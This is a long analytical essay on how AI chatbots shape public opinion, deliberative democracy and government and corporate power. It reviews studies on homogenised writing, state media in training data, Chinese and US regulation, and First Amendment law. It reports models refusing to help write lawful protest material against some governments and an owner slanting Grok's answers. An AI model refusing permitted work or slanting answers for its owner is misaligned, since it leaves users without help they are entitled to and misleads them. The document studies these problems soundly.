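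The same thing can happen when only some voters follow the chatbot. If a quarter of voters do, about 70% of all voters will be right when the chatbot is right (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6), but only 45% when it is wrong (0.75 × 0.6). Once more than a sixth follow it, a wrong answer is likely to produce a wrong majority. Prat's power index is based on the same formula, but with a biased owner instead of an accidental error.

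The example exaggerates the loss. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to one another, so their mistakes are never unrelated. Consulting a second chatbot would also help if it made different mistakes.

### Writing that sounds alike

The most detailed evidence that AI makes political writing more alike comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

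Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities, without knowing that AI was involved. Their ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29. For instance, the standard deviation in how confident the writers seemed fell from 24.1 points to 20.5 on a 100-point scale. AI changed impressions of weak writing the most. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3.

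Writing with AI's help made people seem to readers 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, but also friendlier, less angry, better educated and richer. A politician who judged her constituents by AI-assisted letters would think them calmer, better educated and more certain than they are.

All three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, so switching to another company's chatbot would not restore much variety. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

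Röttger and colleagues also tested remedies. Warning writers about the distortions changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. The researchers then had the model produce several versions and automatically picked the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A company that sells writing assistance therefore has little commercial reason to fix the problem.

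The experiment measured how writers appeared to others, not whether their opinions became more alike. The writers had little at stake, and might have edited a letter to an employer more carefully. But *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI help can improve individual pieces of writing while making a group's ideas less diverse. Such changes may not always have practical consequences. When an online petition site introduced AI, the petitions changed but their results did not, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

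### Do language models return influence to experts?

In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that AI's tendency to give similar answers could be good for public debate. He wrote that social media had let people bypass editors and experts, which gave more influence to popular views that elites had marginalised, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He expects language models to "shift influence back towards expert opinion", as Roper quotes him, which he calls a technocratising effect.

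Williams argues that chatbots will mostly repeat expert opinion, because their makers compete to sell accurate systems and risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if the systems spread falsehoods. He also argues that people will listen. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, his reasons are that a chatbot can draw on encyclopaedic knowledge to answer a person's own question, never loses patience and doesn't talk down to anyone. Williams cites evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories.

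According to Hvylya, he compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to the public. But he claims only an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls language models a "converging" medium because they push people towards a shared picture of reality. For example, after a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she hadn't, which displeased many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which he attributes to training on similar text.

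The economist Lionel Page seems to predict the opposite. His *Power to the laypeople!* (2026) argues that AI will weaken experts' authority. He gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and often answered critics by pointing to his own credentials. The two predictions are compatible, since a patient who asks a chatbot about a doctor's advice may trust that doctor less and the medical literature more.

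#### The Financial Times test

A few weeks after Williams's essay appeared, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He reported that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered conversations towards the centre-left, and Grok steered them towards the centre-right. Committed partisans on both sides still moved towards the middle, on average, when the chatbots had information about their politics.

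According to James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users instead of real people, and gave some of them views taken from the survey. After each discussion, he calculated the simulated user's new position as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's.

This formula largely determines the result in advance. Suppose 0 is far left, 100 is far right and a chatbot's answers sit at 45. A user at 90 moves to 81 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45), and a user at 10 moves to 17. Under the formula, anyone more extreme than the chatbot becomes more moderate. The analysis is therefore useful evidence about where chatbots' answers lie, but it assumes that people respond to them.

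Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% comes from an experiment in which the models were told to persuade, unlike most chatbots. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. That is not quite fair, because Burn-Murdoch says his result held after he accounted for it. But a simulated user can't reproduce years of stored conversations. In the Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory, answers moved slightly towards each user's party, which would keep people politically divided.

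Studies of real people give less support to the idea that AI reduces polarization. The chatbots in the DeliberationBench experiment did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum, which found that ChatGPT's release increased ideological divisions, though users also became less toxic and less hostile to the other side.

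Chatbots might also have little effect on public opinion in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep following little political news. Kotran finds the depolarising theory more plausible, partly because so many people use chatbots to search for information. He cites a Pew survey in which 42% of American adults said they did this. Most of those searches probably aren't about politics, but people who already turn to a chatbot for facts may also ask it about politics.

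### What people learn from chatbots

Chatbots seem to teach people about politics as well as search engines do. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, which Metaxa and Engler summarise, people looked into climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Those who used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral gained as much political knowledge as those who used Google Search.

This result should ease fears that chatbots leave voters misinformed, but it doesn't show that chatbots are an improvement on the sources they replace. The benefit depends on what people would have done otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of believing a post in her feed may learn a lot. If she would have searched the web, she gains mainly convenience. Metaxa and Engler also cite research suggesting that AI summaries lead to shallower knowledge than web searches, so she may even learn less.

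Chatbots have improved since that experiment. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that web search, document retrieval and data analysis are making them more reliable. He thinks they could become a default source of facts within a decade, though he doesn't consider this inevitable (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*).

### AI in group discussion

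Some researchers hope AI can inform citizens and also help them deliberate. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, presented by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024. A language model drafts a statement of the group's common ground, participants rate it, and the model revises it. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) discusses related proposals for language models to summarise what people say and combine their opinions.

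Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that high ratings don't show that anyone reasoned with anyone else. Suppose a village is divided over a wind farm, and the machine proposes "We want clean energy and we want to protect the landscape." Everyone might approve the statement, and it could help a council find a compromise, without anyone learning why their neighbours disagree.

#### How well do AI models deliberate?

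Flechtner's own evidence comes from discussions among AI models only. He had five AI agents in a simulated citizens' assembly discuss topics that real assemblies had debated, with two rounds per topic. He tested 11 models or mixtures of models on 12 topics, in three versions with five repeats each, for 1,980 runs. One version had no discussion, to show how much the answers changed without it.

Before and after the discussion, each agent rated its agreement with a list of considerations and ranked the possible policies. Members of the real assemblies had done the same. Flechtner then calculated the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how similar two participants' ratings are with how similar their policy rankings are. Both similarities are correlations, which run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones:

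index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings correlate at only 0.3. The gap is 0.5, so the index is 0. If a discussion raises the ranking correlation to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. Because the index measures consistency rather than consensus, people who disagree can also score 1, as long as they disagree about policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

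| Measure | Humans | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between participants' views beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The first row shows scores for whether speakers were respectful, gave reasons and engaged with others. AI agents did almost as well as people on this measure, but the index rose less than a third as much for them as for people, even when they were given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. They did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on some ethical disputes, including one over a Swedish city's policy on begging.

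The agents also started with much more similar views than the humans did, partly because most groups were made up of copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner had turned off the random variation in their answers. But groups that mixed models from different companies still had an average distance of only about 9.5, half the human figure. Someone who consults several chatbots may therefore hear less disagreement than she would from several citizens, even if the chatbots favour different parties.

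In a smaller test covering only three topics, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints based on real citizens' answers. This raised the average distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas real citizens had moved more on policies. Flechtner had instructed each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently", which may have made it less likely to change its position.

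The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Flechtner thinks AI can still help deliberation by translating, summarising information and suggesting considerations that a participant has missed, as long as people do the reasoning themselves. *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on deliberation and argues that researchers should ask how AI affects the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. Few citizens sit in an assembly, but many belong to a party, a union or an online community that could come to rely on a chatbot.

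### The risk of depending on one source of facts

If most people get their facts from a few accurate systems, they will have fewer false beliefs to argue over. But an error or deliberate distortion in one of those systems will reach more people.

American television is a precedent for both effects. In the mid-1960s, according to Matthews, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. Viewers shared a broad picture of the world, but it came largely from officials. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that this media environment "helped the government wage a barbaric war in the name of lies".

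Williams and Kotran both expect commercial pressure to keep chatbots accurate. Kotran points out that developers' most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers need reliable facts. This is a good reason to expect accuracy about contracts and share prices, but a weaker reason to expect it about politics. A law firm that would cancel its subscription over an invented court case probably wouldn't cancel over a slanted answer about rent control.

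Some customers may prefer slanted answers. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta tested the AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The tool runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity, but it cited almost nothing except Fox, Just The News, The Epoch Times and The Washington Times. An operator can therefore undo convergence by choosing the tool's sources.

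Even operators that want accuracy have to decide how to treat political disagreement. Anthropic says it aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI emphasises objectivity, and Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue. These aims can conflict with accuracy, because the facts sometimes support one party more than another. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. An operator that found such a lean in its own model could be accused of bias if it did nothing, but correcting the lean could make some answers less accurate.

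## Do governments control these systems, or do companies hold power that governments lack?

Many governments influence what AI systems say, but few can dictate it. China's government comes closest, because companies there need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public. In the United States, a company can probably slant its chatbot's politics in ways that the government could not lawfully order. Governments influence these systems through the law, informal pressure on companies, and the media that models learn from.

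### The media that models learn from

A government that controls its country's press also affects what people can find online in the national language. Developers abroad then collect that text to train their models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes models' answers. They carried out six studies, five of them about China:

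| Question | Method | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is state-coordinated text in training data? | Matched wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched, and up to 24% of those about leaders or institutions | That the text is there |
| Have commercial models learned it? | Gave models the first half of distinctive phrases | Models completed 3% to 10% of them | That they probably saw the text in training |
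| Does it change answers? | Trained an open-weight model further on it | Answers became more favourable to the government in nearly 80% of comparisons | A causal effect on that model |
| Do commercial models answer differently in Chinese? | Asked the same questions in Chinese and English | Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time | An effect of language, but not the reason for it |
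| Does this hold for questions from real users? | Repeated the comparison with users' own questions | The Chinese answer was again usually more favourable | The same |
| Does the pattern extend beyond China? | Compared answers in English and the national language for 37 countries | The less free the press, the more favourable the answers in the national language | A correlation |

The matching documents in the first study were about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the phrasing on official websites also spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer that excluded every official site would still collect much of it.

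#### The training experiment

Only the third study changed the training text. The researchers continued pre-training Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general web text. They then compared each version's answers with the original model's.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that training on state-coordinated documents changed a model's answer to whether China was an autocracy. When the question was put in Chinese, the original model's answer was yes. After the training, the answer was that China was a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". As few as 6,400 documents produced a shift of nearly 80%. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web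 text.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable. Part of the effect may come from training on any Chinese text, though the general text probably contained some recirculated state news. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to commercial models, because documents that a model sees last influence it more, and in ordinary pre-training the study's documents would be scattered among billions of others.

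#### Chinese, English and 37 other languages

Human ratings of GPT-3.5's answers suggest that the difference between Chinese and English answers is not simply a result of models being more positive in Chinese about everything. For questions about other countries, raters preferred the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, close to the 50% expected by chance.

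Companies had retired the models in the study by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the test on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Model Audit* reports that all nine answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. This time, six AI models judged the answers, including four of the nine being tested. The researchers dropped questions that a model had refused in either language, which removed almost a quarter of Gemini's questions.

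The international comparison included only countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live, so that one government could plausibly dominate the text in that language. For newer models, co-author Solomon Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

This strong correlation does not prove that censorship is the cause, because countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online. In a language with little web text, government documents may make up a large share of it even without censorship. Patriotism is a less likely explanation, because models answered about equally favourably in both languages when the country had a free press. That result and the training experiment make the researchers' account the most plausible one, although nobody outside the companies can check it against their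 training data.

Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models. They censored the press to control their own citizens and affected foreign chatbots by accident. Some governments may now be influencing chatbots on purpose. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a NewsGuard editor who warns that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

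Like any influence through training data, this influence is slow and imprecise. It is also strongest in the country's own language, so it mostly reaches people whose newspapers the government already controls. It may still matter to them, because a reader in an unfree country might turn to a foreign chatbot to escape the official version of events and get a milder form of it, with no sign of where it came from.

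DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, does not fit this pattern. The gap between its languages was small, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. They used the official slogan "whole-process people's democracy" to describe the political system. When judges compared the nine models with one another, DeepSeek's odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times the average. Text that circulates mainly in Chinese can't easily explain such answers in English, so they probably have another cause.

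### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models would help users criticise governments. The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 its researchers sent the same requests about ten places to ten models from six companies. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not.

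Two requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Others were for a yes-or-no opinion or for content involving violence. Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or the government in general. The researchers sent each one five times, in English and from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Technical failures left them with 13,524 answers.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

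| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a protest flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles every time, but refused every time for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes replied that it did not criticise any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply in Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real reason.

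#### What could cause the refusals?

The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. It says the cause could be biases in the training data, side effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. Its test also used only a few prompts and ten hand-picked places.

Chinese law alone can't explain the gaps, because American models showed gaps as large as DeepSeek's. Google's management also probably didn't order its models to protect foreign rulers, since one Google model refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and another refused none.

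Training text favourable to the restrictive governments, the mechanism that Waight and colleagues studied, is also a poor explanation for the models' refusals to help criticise them. When the models did produce opinions, these were more likely to favour public support for the permissive governments than for the restrictive ones.

A more plausible cause is caution about users' safety. The models were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. In 57% of those answers, their reasoning mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive places. A developer that teaches a model to avoid endangering people may also unintentionally teach it to avoid helping dissidents. That advice might protect someone in Riyadh, but it doesn't help the demonstrators in the Board's example, who are in Brisbane and want a flyer against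 the Saudi government.

On the opinion questions, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's replies about China favoured the authorities. So did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's replies about China, but only 2% of its replies about Turkey. Caution does not explain DeepSeek's answers about its own country, because Turkey also punishes criticism. The researchers ran both models on Google's computers with the content filters switched off, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

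### China's rules for AI content

Chinese law gives DeepSeek a strong reason to train its models this way. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as pornography and false information. A service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm.

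A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should test for compliance. They should reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

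Because of the last requirement, a developer cannot comply just by making its chatbot avoid politics. It has to teach the model acceptable answers, which may be why an official slogan appeared in DeepSeek's English replies. The rules also cover several control points, from training data to output filters, whereas most governments have no authority over any of them.

The rules do not cover services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China. But a developer that trains one model for every market also gives foreign users a model shaped by those rules. The state can therefore influence users abroad through a company it regulates at home. An owner in a free country can influence users in the same way for his own reasons, as xAI's edits to Grok showed. He doesn't need an official's permission and can refuse an official's request.

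### American orders on "woke AI" and accuracy

The United States has no equivalent of China's approval process. The Trump administration has instead used the government's purchasing power and consumer protection law.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable ideas. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, accept that a government may well be entitled to set such conditions for its own purchases. The conditions could still affect the public if a company finds it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one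 for the government.

A second order, in December 2025, aimed to limit state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies when a state requires companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) published its proposed answer in July, after a 2–0 vote.

#### The FTC's argument

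Inside Privacy (2026) sets out the reasoning. Through their advertising and the nature of the product, AI companies lead customers to reasonably believe that their systems aim to be accurate, objective and useful. A company that deliberately steers its system towards an undisclosed ideological goal therefore misleads customers, which the law forbids. Accidental errors generally don't count. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the goal clearly enough to change what customers expect, and not just in its terms of service.

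The FTC applies this argument to a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. Suppose a developer changes a program that ranks job applicants so that it no longer ranks older people lower, and doesn't tell the employers who use it. Colorado might see the change as preventing discrimination, while the FTC, under the proposal, might see it as deception. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

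At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, and the agency does not appear to have adopted it since. Adopting it would not create a new offence. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance.

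Part of the proposal is reasonable. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) agrees that deception law applies to AI products and cites cases in which the agency acted against false claims about what an AI product could do. The same principle could cover political steering. If a company advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to protect the owner's reputation, customers would have a fair complaint. xAI's February 2025 instruction not to name Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation might be such a case if the company had promised neutrality.

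#### Who decides what is accurate?

The three groups object that the FTC would have to judge which answers are accurate and which are ideological. They argue that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but a whole model, like a search engine's ranking, cannot be accurate in the same sense. There is also no original, unaltered model for a developer to return to. Post-training always involves choices about how to answer, and a model without it is of little use to most people.

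The groups also point to the examples in the FTC's draft, which warns of developers who want to correct "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", both aims of the political left. A later commission could use the same power against models whose answers about vaccines or climate change it disliked. The groups ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer, on the grounds that readers expect the truth.

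The comparison is persuasive for opinions and emphasis, but less so for specific promises. A newspaper that sold advertisers false circulation figures could not defend itself by citing freedom of the press. Under a policy limited to definite claims, such as "we do not instruct our model to favour any party", officials would only have to compare the claim with the company's instructions, without deciding which party was right.

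Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the FTC has overreached before. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress then reduced the agency's powers.

### Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's answers?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government and protects private speakers, even biased ones. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that social media platforms also express themselves when they choose which posts to show and in what order. The Court added that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

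Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the same reasoning covers AI. Developers choose what a model is trained on, which behavior post-training rewards and which instructions the model receives, much as an editor chooses what to print. The groups also argue that users have their own right to receive information, regardless of who or what produced it.

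Courts have not settled when the use of AI models is protected speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI model decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to rule, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

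The argument for protection is strongest where a company has made a recognisable decision, such as an instruction to present both sides of the gun control debate, which resembles an editorial policy. It is harder to see what the company expressed when its model produces a fictitious court case that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw. Users' right to receive information might protect some answers even then.

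If courts accept the groups' argument, American companies will have a power over public debate that their government lacks. The Constitution would protect a company's decision to make its chatbot favour a tax cut, but Congress could not order the company to do so.

First Amendment protection can extend even to a company that carries out a foreign state's wishes. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York residents accused the Chinese search engine of hiding their pro-democracy writings from American users at Beijing's request. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that Baidu's selection of search results was protected speech.

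### Pressure without law: Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Officials can influence companies without issuing an order. In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of open-weight models mainly for software developers. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, the model invented an accusation involving a state trooper and a 1987 campaign. The campaign actually took place in 1998.

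Blackburn called the answer defamation and accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives. "Shut it down until you can control it," she wrote. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, the website where people could try it. The company said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use it through the API, and the copies they had downloaded were unaffected.

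A false accusation of rape can do serious harm, so Google had good reason to act no matter who complained. The senator's other complaint, of bias against conservatives, is more troubling because it could be made about almost any unwelcome answer, whereas an invented crime can be checked against the facts. If a company reacts as quickly to a complaint of bias, a senator can change a model's answers without proving anything in court. The public record doesn't show which complaint led Google to act, or whether it would have acted as fast for a private citizen.

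American law allows officials to criticise and persuade companies but not to coerce them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). This limit is hard to enforce. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, people who blamed White House pressure for the removal of social media posts lost because they could not link the pressure closely enough to the platforms' decisions. Chatbot users would find such a link even harder to prove. The author of a deleted post can notice that it has gone, but if a developer quietly adjusts post-training after a phone call from an official, users cannot identify the answers they would otherwise have received.

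The FTC's proposal could have a similar effect even if it never comes into force. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry that its vagueness invites such pressure. A company that doesn't know what the agency would consider ideological steering may change its model just to avoid an investigation.

### Independent powers or instruments of the state?

On one reading, AI companies have become powers in their own right, operating across borders and answering to no single public. This reading explains why Grok's answers followed its owner's complaints and why two Google models under the same laws treated foreign rulers so differently. It also explains how a decision in San Francisco can determine whether someone in Brisbane gets help with a protest flyer, without any Australian official or voter taking part.

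The other reading is that states can capture companies and use them as instruments. This fits China much better, since a developer there can't legally offer a chatbot to the public without meeting the government's requirements. The first reading also tends to miss that a government can reach a company's offices, employees and customers. Unlike a company, a government can imprison people or ban a competitor.

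A state can influence an AI system without controlling it, so neither government control nor company power accounts for the findings of Waight and colleagues. When an American model is asked about a government that censors its country's press and answers more favourably in that country's language, the government has not taken control of the developer, and the developer may not know about the slant.

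A company's independence from a government therefore depends on what that government can give it or take away. Google could more easily ignore a complaint from a small country where it earns little than one from a senator in Washington. A company that sells to the American government has more to lose from the "woke AI" order than one that doesn't. When governments disagree, as Colorado and the FTC do, a company may be able to choose which one to obey, or it may have to disappoint one of them.

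AI gives its owners influence beyond traditional state power in a limited sense. A private operator in a democracy may use its system to argue for a political party in millions of conversations, which a government agency could not openly do without a scandal or a lawsuit. But the operator has this advantage only as long as the state respects the legal limits on state power.

Concentration makes those limits more important. An official who wanted to influence the American press in 1947 had to deal with hundreds of publishers, while most people who use chatbots now rely on a handful of companies. When there are fewer companies, each owner can do more alone, and a government has fewer people to intimidate. Open-weight models reduce both dangers somewhat, since neither Google nor the senator could take back the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.

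## Does concentrated control undermine deliberative democracy?

Concentrated control of AI systems can undermine deliberative democracy even if the people in control never abuse it, but only to the extent that citizens depend on those systems to form political opinions. At present most citizens don't. The four main arguments against concentration concern different problems. One barely applies to an honest monopoly, and another might have little force against a dishonest company with many rivals.

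### What deliberative democracy requires

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did most to develop the idea of deliberative democracy, described in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) how people in eighteenth-century coffee houses and salons came to debate affairs of state as private individuals. Arguments were supposed to count for more than rank, but critics have pointed out that this debate mostly excluded women and the poor. Habermas thought commercial media, advertising and public relations later turned the debating public into an audience.

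*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) presents Habermas's theory of legitimate law. In this theory, citizens notice problems and argue about them informally, and then parliaments and courts make decisions. A law is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Habermas had set out rules for such a discussion in 1983: anyone able to speak may take part, anyone may question a claim or introduce a new one, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this. No real debate fully follows these rules, but they help to identify what is wrong with a debate.

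Habermas returned to the subject of the media in 2022 with *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics*. He argued that platforms let everyone become an author but do not take responsibility for content as editors did. In his view, much online talk is now neither properly public nor private. He concluded that a democracy has a constitutional duty to maintain media in which citizens can form opinions together.

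Cohen and Fung, in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* (2021), offer a more practical standard. They list five rights and opportunities that citizens need, and apply them to twentieth-century mass media and to social media. The last column of this table extends their list to a dominant AI system.

| Condition | What citizens need | What a dominant AI system could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Freedom of speech and association | Little directly, since an operator cannot jail anyone for speaking |
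| Expression | A fair chance to address others | It could leave some people's arguments out of its answers |
| Access | Reliable information about public affairs | It could greatly improve access, or give everyone the same wrong answer |
| Diversity | A good chance to hear competing views | It could explain many views, but its operator would influence which came first |
| Communicative power | A good chance to develop ideas with others and act on them | It could help people organise, or give them less reason to seek one another out |

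Cohen and Fung add that most citizens must care about the truth, treat one another with civility and argue in terms of the common good.

Few conversations meet all these standards, and they may not need to. In 2012 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors argued that people should judge a deliberative system as a whole, since a partisan newspaper or an angry protest can improve public debate if other parts of the system make up for its faults. They also warned that the parts can become so closely linked that they stop correcting one another, and that one interest can come to dominate many of them. A slanted chatbot would do limited harm in a country with plenty of independent critics, but more if reporters, teachers and legislators all used it to check their work.

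### Unequal opportunities to influence opinion

The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker argued in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007) that a democracy should spread ownership of the media widely, for much the same reason that it gives everyone one vote. He also saw dispersed ownership as a safeguard against owners who use their outlets to gain office, as Berlusconi did. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

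1. Laws are legitimate only if citizens have a fair opportunity to influence the opinions behind them.
2. The operator of a dominant AI system has a far greater opportunity to do this than other citizens.
3. The operator has no fair claim to that advantage.
4. Therefore, a dominant AI system makes the laws less legitimate.

One objection is that elites such as editors, preachers, professors and union leaders have always led public opinion, so if the first premise rules that out, no democracy has ever been legitimate. Lazar and Manuali accept that political influence can never be equal, because some people have to hold office and others don't want to. In their view, democratic procedures affirm citizens' equality by giving each an equal right to contribute to the decisions that control political power.

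This is a good objection to a demand for equal influence, but the first premise requires only a fair opportunity. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, compares reaching an audience to getting a job. Talent and effort may properly affect who succeeds, but irrelevant advantages should not.

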